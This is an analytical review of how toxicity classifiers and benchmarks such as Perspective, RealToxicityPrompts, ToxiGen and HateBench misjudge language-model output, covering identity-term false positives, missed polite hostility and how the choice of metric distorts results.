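| All three methods | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

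For the human ratings, the researchers chose 300 continuations from each version. At least three of 49 annotators read each one and judged whether it added to the toxicity of the prompt. High scores had become rare, so the researchers oversampled them, taking 15% of the texts from scores above 0.75 and another 15% from scores between 0.5 and 0.75. They weighted the ratings to correct for this when calculating averages. Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.49, close to the 0.45 that Wulczyn and colleagues got for personal attacks on Wikipedia.

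Average human ratings and Perspective scores fell together and ranked the versions in largely the same order. Detoxification therefore worked, and Perspective scores roughly indicated which version was less toxic.

The classifier was much worse at identifying the toxic texts. Among continuations that scored above 0.75, raters found far fewer toxic than expected from their scores, and the gap widened as detoxification became stronger. After the strongest measures, most of these continuations were false positives. Within this range, the scores also became less correlated with the ratings. For toxic prompts, the correlation fell from 0.65 in the original model to 0.13 after strict training-data filtering.

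These findings rest on few texts. The sampling plan called for only 45 per version in the top range, and the version that combined all three methods had just three. Having so few may also explain why that version's overall correlation was as high as the original model's, since there were hardly any false positives to lower it.

### What Perspective still flagged

After strict training-data filtering, many of the remaining flags were on text about gay people. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5, up from 4.1% in the original model, where it appeared in 0.7% of all continuations. The share of these high-scoring continuations containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

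The share of flagged continuations that contain "gay" can rise even if the model doesn't write about gay people more often. Suppose Perspective flags 1,000 continuations from the original model, and 41 of them (about 4%) contain "gay". If filtering removes 90% of the other flagged continuations but none of these 41, about 137 flagged continuations remain, and 30% of them contain the word.

Not all of these flags were mistakes. One researcher read 50 random continuations, apparently from this group, and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. The clear mistakes included a cheerful anniversary message to gay friends, which scored 0.89, and a travel blurb recommending a city for a gay and lesbian weekend break, which scored 0.80.

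Other false positives were unrelated to identity. Welbl and colleagues print seven high-scoring continuations from the version with strict training-data filtering and output filtering. One describes a beer with "a hint of spiciness" (0.90), and another advertises a double bass course that covers spiccato, a bowing technique (0.95). Both words begin with a four-letter slur for Hispanic people. Six of the seven texts contain that slur or a variant spelling of it within a word, including one about oysters and one about the television channel Spike. The seventh reviews a music program called Idiot B+.

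Classifiers often split unfamiliar words into pieces, and a piece of "spiccato" may match the slur. Seven hand-picked examples cannot prove that this caused the high scores, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance. A test on news comments could easily miss such an error because "spiccato" rarely appears in them.

### Why detoxification leaves a classifier's errors behind

Precision falls when toxic text becomes rare, so some increase in the share of false positives is unsurprising. The output filter also affects which false positives remain, because it removes continuations that the BERT classifier scores high. The two classifiers therefore disagree on any that Perspective still flags.

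Suppose, with invented figures, that Perspective flags 1,000 continuations, of which 700 are toxic and 300 are harmless. The BERT classifier also flags 95% of the toxic ones but 40% of the harmless ones, because it shares only some of Perspective's errors. If the filter replaces everything BERT flags with text that neither classifier flags, Perspective still flags 35 toxic and 180 harmless continuations. False positives rise from 30% to 84% of Perspective's flags, although Perspective hasn't changed.

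If Perspective had been both the filter and the evaluator, few high scores would have remained, and the false positives would have been harder to notice. The filter would have discarded the anniversary message along with the insults, and any toxic text with a low score would have passed both the filter and the evaluation. Training a model to lower its Perspective score has the same weakness, because avoiding a harmless topic that the classifier scores highly lowers the score just as avoiding abuse does.

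Welbl and colleagues therefore doubt that lowering the toxicity scores further would help. They could not tell whether it would make the output less toxic to human readers or only add to the side effects.

### Prompts in African American English

The researchers also had the model continue tweets in African American English and in White-aligned English. The human rating in the table is the average share of raters who judged a continuation toxic, with its standard error in brackets.

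| Version and dialect of the prompt | Toxicity probability by Perspective | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, African American English | 0.72 | 0.11 (0.04) |
| Original model, White-aligned English | 0.59 | 0.10 (0.02) |
| Strict training-data filtering, African American English | 0.22 | 0.02 (0.03) |
| Strict training-data filtering, White-aligned English | 0.14 | 0.04 (0.04) |

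Perspective scored the output from prompts in African American English as more toxic, before and after filtering, but human raters found similar levels of toxicity for both dialects. Welbl and colleagues take this as a warning against relying on automatic evaluation alone.

The human ratings cover 100 continuations per version and dialect, which is too few to show that there was no difference. For the original model, the difference of 0.01 has a margin of error of about 0.09, so continuations of prompts in African American English could have been 8 percentage points less toxic or 10 points more toxic than the others.

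The two columns also measure different things. Toxicity probability counts a prompt if even one of its continuations scores above the threshold, which magnifies small differences. If each prompt had 25 continuations, all equally likely to be flagged, 0.72 would mean that Perspective flagged about 5% of continuations, and 0.59 about 3.5%. Prompts vary in how much toxicity they provoke, so the real shares were probably higher. But a gap of a few points between the dialects would be too small to show up in these human ratings.

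The human rating of 0.11 may also be too high, because nobody told the raters to consider dialect. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, raters who were told to do so were more lenient. If the rating is too high, Perspective exaggerated the difference between the dialects by more than the table shows.

### What detoxified models lose

A model that avoids text that a classifier scores as toxic may become worse at handling similar but harmless text. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested this on GPT-2 with four methods of detoxification: steering, choosing the least toxic of ten outputs, further training on harmless comments, and GeDi, which combines the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model. All four methods used Civil Comments to determine what counts as toxic.

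They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model does about as well as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words each time. The test texts were harmless tweets in White-aligned English, versions of the same tweets in African American English, and tweets that mention minority identities. With steering, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the White-aligned English tweets and 4.3 on those that mention minority identities.

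Stronger detoxification widened the perplexity gap between dialects for every method for which the researchers measured it. Without detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. With GeDi at its strongest setting in the comparison, which is an extreme case, it was almost 400 times as high.

Xu and colleagues used Perspective to remove toxic tweets from the test sets. This would also have removed harmless tweets that Perspective wrongly flags, and a detoxified model presumably handles those worst. The damage from detoxification may therefore be larger than they found.

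Crowd workers compared continuations from each detoxified model with those from ordinary GPT-2, using 50 prompts in African American English and 50 in White-aligned English. The detoxified models' text was less toxic but tended to stray from the topic, especially after the African American English prompts. Workers preferred GeDi for staying on topic only half as often after those prompts as after the White-aligned ones. Welbl and colleagues' human raters found almost no loss of quality, but they were rating continuations of ordinary web text.

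These false positives occur because the training data link identity terms and dialect with toxicity, as Dixon and colleagues and Sap and colleagues found in comment classifiers. Xu and colleagues argue that the harm affects how well models understand text as well as how they write it, so speakers of African American English might have to switch dialects to get good service. They also mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

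Filtering the training data had similar effects in the experiments by Welbl and colleagues. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors about equally well, with losses (the logarithm of perplexity) of 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering raised the loss more for sentences about female actors. Among the four ethnic groups tested, the loss rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which had been the easiest to predict.

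### How a small loss can hide a missing topic

Loss can also stay low while a topic disappears almost completely from a model's output. Suppose a filter accepts a flagged text only with probability ε and otherwise makes the model try again. The new probability of that text is

new probability = old probability × ε ÷ overall acceptance rate

The overall acceptance rate is at most 1, so the new probability is at least ε times the old one. Loss is the negative logarithm of a text's probability divided by its length in tokens, n. This gives

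increase in loss ≤ −ln(ε) ÷ n

If the filter lets through one flagged text in 100 million, −ln(ε) is 18.4, and the loss on a 500-token text rises by less than 0.04, compared with a normal loss of about 2.4 on web text. A filter that rejected every passage about female actresses, even harmless ones, would therefore barely change the loss on long documents. Welbl and colleagues conclude that a large difference in loss between groups is evidence of bias, but that bias can exist even when the difference is small.

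### When one tool filters the data and grades the result

Hartmann and colleagues describe developers using Perspective both to remove high-scoring documents before training and to score the model's output afterwards. The filter also removes harmless text that Perspective wrongly scores high. The final evaluation cannot reveal this loss because it scores only what the model still writes.

In an invented example, a model produces 1,000 outputs. Twenty are toxic, and Perspective flags all of them. Another 50 are harmless texts about gay people, and Perspective flags ten of those. If filtering the training data halves the number of these harmless outputs and changes nothing else, the flags fall from 30 to 25. The evaluator will report a 17% reduction in toxicity, although the model is as toxic as before and now writes less about gay people.

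The same circularity affects classifiers and detoxification methods. Researchers have trained systems on Perspective's scores and then tested them against Perspective or benchmarks it had labelled. A system that copies Perspective's mistakes does well on such a test. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that a measuring tool must be independent of what it evaluates, but they base this on earlier studies and did not test the circularity themselves.

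Welbl and colleagues came close to such a test. They filtered training data with Perspective because it most closely matched their automatic evaluation, then used human raters as a separate check. The raters confirmed that the filtered models were less toxic. But the models had also become worse at modeling text about women and ethnic minorities. The toxicity scores did not show this, and the researchers found it only by measuring loss for each group.

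Using a second classifier does not fully solve the problem of filtering and grading with the same tool. The researchers filtered outputs with BERT to avoid this problem, but BERT was trained on Jigsaw's data, so the two classifiers were likely to share some errors.

### An audit of five moderation systems

*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) examined which groups' stories an AI writing tool might block. The study tested Perspective, the moderation services of Google and OpenAI, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's language model Claude with a moderation prompt from Anthropic. The nine identity groups were men, women, white, non-white, Christian, non-Christian, straight and LGBT people, and people with disabilities.

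For systems that return a yes-or-no verdict, the researchers divided the false-positive rate for harmless texts about a group by the rate for all harmless texts. A ratio of 2 means the system wrongly flags harmless texts about the group at twice the overall rate. For Perspective and Google's service, which return scores, they divided the median score for harmless texts about the group by the median for all harmless texts. OpenAI's service returns both, and the table uses its verdicts. Each cell shows the highest ratio and the group it applies to.

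| System | What the ratio compares | Comment datasets | "Generative AI" datasets | Sentence templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Median scores | 1.58 (LGBT) | 1.22 (men) | 3.60 (LGBT) |
| Google | Median scores | 1.20 (non-Christian) | 3.58 (non-Christian) | 2.16 (Christian and non-Christian) |
| OpenAI | Flags | 2.19 (non-Christian) | 5.05 (men) | 3.59 (LGBT) |
| Llama Guard | Flags | 2.33 (white) | 2.35 (non-Christian) | 1.75 (non-white) |
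| Claude | Flags | 1.97 (white) | 2.96 (men) | 5.15 (white) |

Perspective looks good in the first two columns of results, and Proebsting and colleagues credit Jigsaw's long work on identity bias. But its ratios are based on median scores, so they cannot be compared directly with those of systems that return verdicts. If the median score is 0.05 for all harmless texts and 0.079 for those about LGBT people, the ratio is 1.58 even if no text comes near a threshold of 0.5. The median can also miss a serious problem. If 40% of a group's harmless texts score 0.9 and the rest score very low, the ratio may be below 1 even though Perspective wrongly flags that 40%.

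Ratios of flags also don't show how common the errors are. On the templates, OpenAI's ratio of 3.59 comes from 79 false flags on more than 7,000 harmless sentences about LGBT people, or about 1%. Claude's ratio of 5.15 comes from false flags on about a third of the harmless sentences about white people.

#### Film plots as a stand-in for generated text

Most texts in the "generative AI" datasets are human-written plot summaries of films and television episodes, taken from Wikipedia, IMDb and The Movie Database. The researchers chose them because they resemble the stories that users might ask a model to write. They counted a summary as harmless if the film or episode was rated suitable for teenagers aged 13 or 14. The remaining texts came from a dataset OpenAI had published for testing moderation systems. A low ratio on this collection is weak evidence of how Perspective would treat a chatbot's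 answers.

Even the comparison between groups is doubtful, because OpenAI's dataset supplies far more of the texts for some groups than for others. The next table shows the percentage of each group's texts, including harmful ones, that come from OpenAI's dataset, alongside Perspective's ratio for that group.

| Group | Share of texts from OpenAI's dataset | Perspective's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 49% | 1.22 |
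| Non-Christian | 22% | 1.19 |
| White | 14% | 1.04 |
| Non-white | 14% | 1.04 |
| Women | 13% | 1.03 |
| LGBT | 7% | 0.93 |
| Disability | 5% | 0.97 |
| Christian | 4% | 0.88 |
| Straight | 0.5% | 0.89 |

The two columns rise and fall almost together. OpenAI's texts include frank discussions of sex and violence, so even the harmless ones probably score higher than plot summaries. If so, the ratio of 1.22 for men may mostly reflect where the texts came from. Within OpenAI's dataset, texts about LGBT people had Perspective's highest ratio, 1.57, almost the same as on comments. But that comparison included only 29 harmless texts about them.

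The templates, which Dixon and colleagues wrote to test Perspective's predecessors, give the clearest evidence about identity terms because the sentences are the same for every group. Years after Jigsaw began correcting the bias, the median score for LGBT terms was still 3.6 times the overall median. The ratio was 2.92 for disability terms and 2.28 for terms about straight people, compared with about 0.5 for men and women. So Perspective still gives higher scores to sentences that contain little besides a word for sexual orientation, and it would do the same if a language model had written them.

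#### What the systems objected to

The researchers also read harmless texts that Perspective had scored high, 50 from each type of dataset. In the comments, the high scores mostly came from coarse language, even when the writer was not insulting anybody. One person had written that a new fringe made them "feel like a whole new bitch". In the other datasets, 24 of the 50 texts involved violence, usually in a plot summary, and 19 fitted none of the researchers' categories, including one that described Peppa Pig and her brother dressing up as their parents.

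The newer systems made different mistakes on comments. Political speech accounted for 42 of the 50 false positives examined for OpenAI's service and 35 of the 50 for Claude, compared with six of the 50 high-scoring texts for Perspective. Where flags came with reasons, the reasons often matched stereotypes. The systems tended to associate disability with self-harm, both LGBT and straight people with sexual content, and non-Christian religions with hate.

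### Tests on chat models

No published study appears to have compared Perspective's toxicity scores with human ratings of everyday answers from a chat model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence is about older models, hate speech or other classifiers.

The largest human-rated test is HateBench, although many of its texts came from jailbroken models. Shen and colleagues had at least two of three researchers label each text, and agreement was high (alpha = 0.85). Agreement was lowest, at 0.61, for OPT, an older Meta model whose texts were often harder to interpret.

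HateBench suggests that false positives can outnumber correct flags even when hateful text is common. Perspective flagged 54% of GPT-4's harmless texts. If it also flagged 87% of GPT-4's hateful texts, its average across the six models, then 58% of its flags on GPT-4's texts were false positives. The same calculation gives 8% for GPT-3.5.

As with HateXplain, some of these false positives would be correct if the test were for toxicity rather than hate. For example, a compliment strengthened with a swearword is not hateful, but a rater following Jigsaw's instructions might call it toxic.

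Becker and colleagues included two models from 2025 when they repeated the study, but most of their labels came from a language model, GPT-5-mini. Of the original HateBench texts that people had considered harmless, GPT-5-mini labelled 18% as hateful. A classifier that made the same mistake would be credited with a correct flag, so its false-positive rate would look too low. GPT-5-mini was also less accurate on texts about Asian, Black and non-binary people than on texts about Christians or men, so its labels are a weak basis for comparing errors between groups.

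*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) compares OpenAI's moderation service with human ratings of answers to harmless requests that include harmful material. The service agreed with the labels that two doctoral researchers gave 600 answers 81% of the time. That figure counts false positives and missed harm together, so it does not show how often the service flagged a harmless answer. The human labels also had gaps because one annotator did not recognise some of the rarer slurs.

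## Harmful text that the classifiers miss

When a classifier misses toxic text, the language model that wrote it looks safer than it is. Toxicity classifiers rely heavily on swearwords, slurs and other openly hostile words, so they tend to miss politely worded hostility. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective missed 21% of the hate in mostly explicit posts, but 55% of the stereotypes and implied hate.

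### Polite hostility in human-written text

Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, built a benchmark called SASS from the kinds of remark that Perspective handles badly. One of them is "You look so good in that dress, and probably even better with it off." Perspective scored it 0.229, while the human rating was 0.85.

SASS consists of 250 short texts in ten categories. Eight categories contain toxic text, such as sexual harassment, stereotyping and blackmail. One contains harmless text that a classifier is likely to flag, and one contains neutral sentences. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught 5% of the toxic texts. GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt, caught 52%.

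Perspective's result is so low partly because of how the researchers chose the texts. For each toxic category, they wrote 15 texts that they had confirmed Perspective scored below 0.5, then used what they had learned to write ten more without checking the scores. The published rates imply that Perspective caught nine of 181 toxic texts, and all nine must have been among the 80 unchecked texts. At least 61 of those 80 were toxic, so Perspective caught at most 15% of the unchecked toxic texts.

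The human ratings are also open to question because they average the three researchers' own ratings. SASS classifies "You shouldn't think that way" as gaslighting, and Perspective gave it 0.11. Many readers would want to know who said it to whom before calling it toxic. Piedras and colleagues suspect that Perspective misses such remarks because its training labels reflect majority opinion, but they did not collect ratings from outsiders to check. If they are right, some of the low scores accurately predict how most people would react, and the mistake would be using majority opinion to measure harm to a minority.

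The evidence that Perspective relies on swearwords is clearer. It scored all 18 harmless texts with a swearword above 0.5, including one in which somebody celebrates getting a job. They were more than half of the 34 texts it flagged in the whole benchmark.

The researchers also tested both systems on 1,000 tweets from an existing hate-speech benchmark, which nobody had selected to fool Perspective. Perspective's F1 was 0.48 on these tweets and 0.08 on SASS, while GPT-3's was 0.52 and 0.61. SASS is therefore useful for finding what Perspective misses, but results on it greatly exaggerate how often Perspective misses harmful content in ordinary text.

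### Why detoxified models may be harder to judge

A chatbot in ordinary use writes fluently and seldom swears, so any hostility in its answers is likely to be politely worded. Filtering with a toxicity classifier also removes mainly the text that classifiers recognise.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 700 of a model's 100,000 outputs are openly abusive and 300 are politely hostile. A classifier catches 90% of the open abuse and 20% of the polite hostility, or 690 of the 1,000 toxic outputs. The developer then removes nine-tenths of the open abuse but none of the polite hostility. The model now produces 370 toxic outputs, of which the classifier catches 123. The number of toxic outputs has fallen by 63%, but the number caught has fallen by 82%. The classifier's true-positive rate has dropped from 69% to 33%, although the classifier is unchanged.

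### ToxiGen and the classifiers trained on it

Hartvigsen and colleagues created ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups written by GPT-3, to provide examples of hostility without hostile words. For each of the 13 groups, they gathered harmless sentences from blogs and news articles, and toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. They gave GPT-3 random selections of these sentences as prompts, read what it wrote and added the best results to the examples. Once the examples reliably produced the intended kind of text, GPT-3 wrote roughly 10,000 harmless and 10,000 toxic statements about each group.

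For about 14,000 statements, the researchers also steered GPT-3 towards wording that HateBERT, an existing abuse classifier, would misclassify. HateBERT misclassified 26% of a sample of these, compared with 17% of ordinary ToxiGen statements. But steering made the supposedly toxic statements milder. People judged only 40% of them toxic, compared with 68% without steering, so some of the low scores were correct.

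The researchers then tested HateBERT and a toxicity classifier based on RoBERTa before and after training them on ToxiGen. The table gives the AUC, which is 0.5 for a classifier that guesses at random.

| Test set | HateBERT, before | HateBERT, after | RoBERTa, before | RoBERTa, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen statements rated by people | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
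| Tweets with implicit hate | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Vidgen and colleagues' adversarial entries | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Before the extra training, both classifiers did little better than chance on ToxiGen. In an early draft, Hartvigsen and colleagues give examples that existing classifiers got wrong. A claim that a group had been "bred to be good at sports and entertainment" scored 13%, while a statement that child abuse, racism and sexism are wrong scored 73%.

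Training nearly solved the problem on ToxiGen but helped much less on the three human-written sets. The classifiers seem to have learned more about how GPT-3 responds to these prompts than about implicit hostility in general.

Three annotators rated how harmful each of 792 statements would be if a person had written it and if an AI system had written it. The two ratings did not differ significantly. Most annotators also thought that humans had written about 90% of the statements.

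Hartvigsen and colleagues released both trained classifiers, so evaluators could use them to score other models' output, and Amazon's evaluation service now lets users do this. A ToxiGen classifier is a sensible choice for scoring statements that resemble GPT-3's, but the results on human-written text give little reason to trust a low score on other text.

A later experiment also suggests that classifiers trained on ToxiGen learn to recognise the prompts. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) trained one BERT classifier on ToxiGen and another on Jigsaw's comments, and tested each on held-out text from its own source. Accuracy was 84.5% on ToxiGen and 92.9% on the comments. If people agree with labels throughout ToxiGen as often as they did in Hartvigsen and colleagues' sample, a classifier that always agreed with people would match only about 81%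 of the labels. The ToxiGen classifier matched more, presumably because it had picked up traces of the prompts.

Comparing the two accuracies also gives little evidence about whether machine-written toxicity is harder to detect. ToxiGen is evenly split between classes, whereas 46,000 of the 50,000 comments with group labels fall into one class, so always choosing that class would give 92% accuracy. Furniturewala and Zubiaga compared target groups only on text they had altered to mislead the classifiers, and found that a repair to the classifier helped much more for some groups than for others.

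### A model trained on a misogynist forum

ToxiGen tests classifiers on single statements. In *Measuring Misogyny in Natural Language Generation*, Snoswell, Nelson and colleagues (2023) instead tested whether a classifier could detect that a whole model had become more misogynistic. They trained one copy of Pythia, an open language model, on posts from r/Incels, a forum for "involuntary celibates" that Reddit banned in 2017. They trained another copy on posts from r/ForeverAlone, a Reddit forum about loneliness. Earlier researchers had read both forums closely and found r/ForeverAlone much less misogynistic.

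Each model generated 25 continuations of each prompt taken from RealToxicityPrompts. The researchers scored these with Detoxify because Perspective's free quota of one request a second was too low. They also counted continuations containing terms from a misogyny lexicon that subject experts had compiled. In the table, worst-case toxicity is based on the highest score among a prompt's continuations.

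| Model | Worst-case toxicity | Share flagged by Detoxify | Share matching the lexicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Pythia | 49.4% | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| Trained on r/Incels | 35.1% | 12.0% | 9.4% |
| Trained on r/ForeverAlone | 76.7% | 9.1% | 5.5% |

Training on r/Incels made the model considerably safer as measured by Detoxify's average worst-case toxicity. Yet Detoxify flagged its continuations almost twice as often as the original model's, and the lexicon also ranked it worst. The two Detoxify results can both be true if the r/Incels model's toxic continuations were concentrated on fewer prompts. The average worst case counts only the most toxic continuation of each prompt, so ten flagged continuations raise it less when they all come from one prompt than when they come from ten different prompts.

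So Detoxify's scores partly reflected the change, and the misleading result comes largely from how the worst-case measure summarises them. Detoxify did less well on the other forum. It flagged the r/ForeverAlone model more often than the original, although the lexicon found slightly less misogyny.

The lexicon also has weaknesses, since a list of terms cannot distinguish a misogynistic remark from one that quotes misogyny to condemn it. Snoswell and colleagues preferred the lexicon's ranking because it matched what was known about the forums, but they had not yet analysed the models' outputs by reading them, and they describe the results as preliminary. The r/ForeverAlone collection was also about three times as large as the r/Incels one, so the models may differ for reasons other than misogyny.

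### Evidence that generated text is easier to classify

In some tests, classifiers have done better on generated text than on human writing. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, combined five existing datasets and had students, after training, relabel about 11,500 texts. They tested 13 methods, including Perspective, language models and classifiers trained on part of the new collection. On a test set of 982 texts, accuracy was 20% higher for text generated by GPT-3 than for text written by people.

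All the GPT-3 text came from ToxiGen, which made up 40% of the test set. It consists mostly of single, self-contained statements about a named group, written in response to examples that were either clearly friendly or clearly hostile. Hartvigsen and colleagues' annotators found only 4% of their sample ambiguous. The human-written part came from social media and online comments, where a reader may need the rest of the conversation. The trained classifiers' training data also included other ToxiGen statements. The gap therefore probably comes more from how the collection was built than from any general difference between machine and human writing. Atil and colleagues do not report the gap separately for each method, so it is unclear whether it applies to Perspective at all.

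Perspective's accuracy in TRuST was 50%, no better than guessing. The researchers used a threshold of 0.20, which had performed best on a separate sample. At that threshold, Perspective caught 77% of toxic texts, but its precision was 48%, which implies that it also flagged about 75% of the harmless ones. A threshold low enough to catch most of the toxicity therefore made its flags almost useless for telling toxic texts from harmless ones in this collection.

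HateBench gives stronger evidence that classifiers can recognise generated hate, since Perspective caught 87% of the hateful texts. But Shen and colleagues obtained 3,301 of those 3,641 texts with jailbreaks, and they suggest that jailbroken models write more openly toxic sentences. It is also uncertain how much better Perspective performs on generated text than on human-written posts. Its F1 on the human-written posts was 0.68 in the original study, but 0.48 when Becker and colleagues repeated the test with thresholds they chose themselves.

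A fairer test of the effect of wording would express the same hostile opinion twice, once openly and once politely. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) did roughly this in *SoftHateBench*. They used language models to turn the opinions behind hateful posts into 4,745 reasonable-sounding arguments that appeal to values such as public safety. Conventional classifiers, general language models and safety-screening models all detected these arguments less reliably than open hate. Detection improved when Su and colleagues supplied the unstated steps of the argument, which suggests that the systems had trouble inferring where it led. However, they kept only arguments that passed a safety filter, which removed some of the arguments that were easier to detect.

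Together, these tests suggest that detection depends more on how openly hostile a text is than on whether a person or a machine wrote it.

### What a low toxicity figure rules out

A low flagged share does limit how much toxic text a model can be producing, but the limit depends on the kind of toxicity. If a classifier catches a known share of one kind, the flagged share must be at least that true-positive rate multiplied by the share of outputs of that kind. Rearranging gives

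share of outputs of that kind ≤ flagged share ÷ true-positive rate for that kind

Suppose Perspective flags 0.5% of a model's outputs. The table shows the limits implied by its true-positive rates in three tests.

| Kind of text | Test | True-positive rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate written mostly by jailbroken models | HateBench | 87% | 0.6% |
| Stereotypes and implied hate | Social Bias Inference Corpus | 45% | 1.1% |
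| Polite hostility chosen to evade Perspective | SASS | 5% | 10% |

These limits are illustrative, because each true-positive rate applies only to a particular collection and threshold, and the SASS rate is deliberately pessimistic. They are also maximums, so the model may produce no polite hostility at all. A flagged share of 0.5% is good evidence that open abuse is rare, but it is weak evidence about subtler harm. It sets no useful limit on how often the model gives dangerous help in courteous language.

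To find out how much a classifier misses, people have to read outputs it did not flag. If they read 300 of these outputs, chosen at random, and find nothing toxic, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged outputs are toxic by those readers' standards.

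## How benchmarks turn scores into a toxicity figure

A benchmark reduces thousands of scores to one or two figures per model. The calculations so far have used the simplest figure, the share of outputs flagged. Many published evaluations instead report the highest toxicity score among several outputs for each prompt, which makes false positives affect the result much more.

### RealToxicityPrompts

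In 2020, Gehman and colleagues created RealToxicityPrompts, the set of 100,000 sentence openings that became a standard test. They wanted to imitate autocomplete, where a person types the start of a sentence and the model finishes it. The test works like this:

1. The researchers used Perspective to score sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and picked 25,000 from each quarter of the scale.
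2. They cut each sentence in half. The first half became the prompt, which counted as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.5. About 22% of the prompts were toxic by this standard.
3. A language model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long.
4. Perspective scores every continuation by itself, without the prompt.

RealToxicityPrompts selected sentences by their Perspective score because toxic sentences are rare on the web. But a harmless sentence that Perspective scored 0.9 went into the top quarter of the score range along with real insults, so Perspective's mistakes are more common in the set than in ordinary web text.

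Gehman and colleagues reported two figures for each model. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. The table gives their results for four models. One of these, CTRL, accepts a code for the kind of text it should write, and the researchers tested it with the codes for web text and Wikipedia.

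| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, other prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, web text | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

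If every continuation had the same independent chance of being flagged, GPT-3's toxicity probability of 0.50 on non-toxic prompts would mean that 2.7% of continuations were flagged.

### Several figures from the same scores

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) uses the same prompts but a different calculation. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues describe its procedure in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. Each model continues 1,000 of the prompts five times, and the main figure is the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that score above the threshold. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual test, also reports average toxicity, the mean of all the scores.

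These figures can look very different even for the same scores. Suppose a model writes five continuations for each of two prompts:

| Prompt | Scores of the five continuations |
|---|---|
| A | 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10, 0.55 |
| B | 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.45 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the four figures are:

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum toxicity | (0.55 + 0.45) ÷ 2 | 0.50 |
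| Toxicity probability | 1 of 2 prompts | 50% |
| Toxic fraction | 1 of 10 continuations | 10% |
| Average toxicity | 1.35 ÷ 10 | 0.135 |

The choice of figure can also change how models rank. In the HELM results for toxic prompts that Pozzobon and colleagues tabulate, OpenAI's text-curie-001 was the 15th least toxic of 37 models on expected maximum toxicity but the 35th on toxic fraction, even though both figures were calculated from the same continuations.

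As with the model trained on r/Incels, text-curie-001's flagged continuations seem to have been concentrated on fewer prompts. Perspective flagged at least one text-curie-001 continuation for 24.7% of the toxic prompts, the same share as for GPT-NeoX-20B. But on the prompts with a flagged continuation, it flagged an average of about 2.2 of text-curie-001's five continuations and 1.6 of GPT-NeoX-20B's. Someone who sends each prompt once is therefore more likely to get a flagged answer from text-curie-001, and only the toxic fraction reflects that.

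If a model writes the same toxic continuation five times, HELM counts it once but still divides by five when calculating the toxic fraction, so a model that repeats itself can look less toxic than it is. Pozzobon and colleagues warn that this and other departures from the original procedure make HELM's results incomparable with those of papers that followed that procedure closely.

Papers do not always use the terms "toxicity probability" and "expected maximum toxicity" consistently. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) describes the first as the average score across outputs and the second as the highest score a model could reach. For Meta's LLaMa 3.1 8B on toxic prompts, it reports a toxicity probability of 98.75% and an expected maximum toxicity of 0.84. An average cannot be higher than the maximum, so at least one of the descriptions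 must be wrong. The figures would make sense under the definitions of Gehman and colleagues.

### More continuations, more false positives

With toxicity probability, every extra continuation is another chance for a false positive. Suppose a model never writes anything toxic, and the classifier's false-positive rate is f. If the mistakes are independent, the share of prompts with at least one flag among k continuations is

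toxicity probability = 1 − (1 − f)^k

| False-positive rate | 1 continuation | 5 continuations | 10 continuations | 25 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 12% |
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 22% |
| 2% | 2% | 9.6% | 18% | 40% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 72% |

If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless continuations, a model that produces only harmless text has a toxicity probability of 40% under the rules of RealToxicityPrompts and about 10% with HELM's five continuations.

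Expected maximum toxicity rises with the number of continuations in the same way. If 2% of the harmless continuations score 0.8 and the rest score 0.1, the average score is 0.11, but the expected maximum is 0.17 with five continuations and 0.38 with 25. The highest score is likely to come from the continuation on which the classifier's error is largest.

In practice, the mistakes are correlated, because continuations of the same prompt tend to be about the same thing. A prompt about a gay couple will probably get 25 continuations about a gay couple. Suppose the false-positive rate is 11% for a tenth of the prompts and 1% for the others, which is still 2% overall. The toxicity probability with 25 continuations is then 29% instead of 40%. If all the false positives came from 2% of the prompts, it would be 2%.

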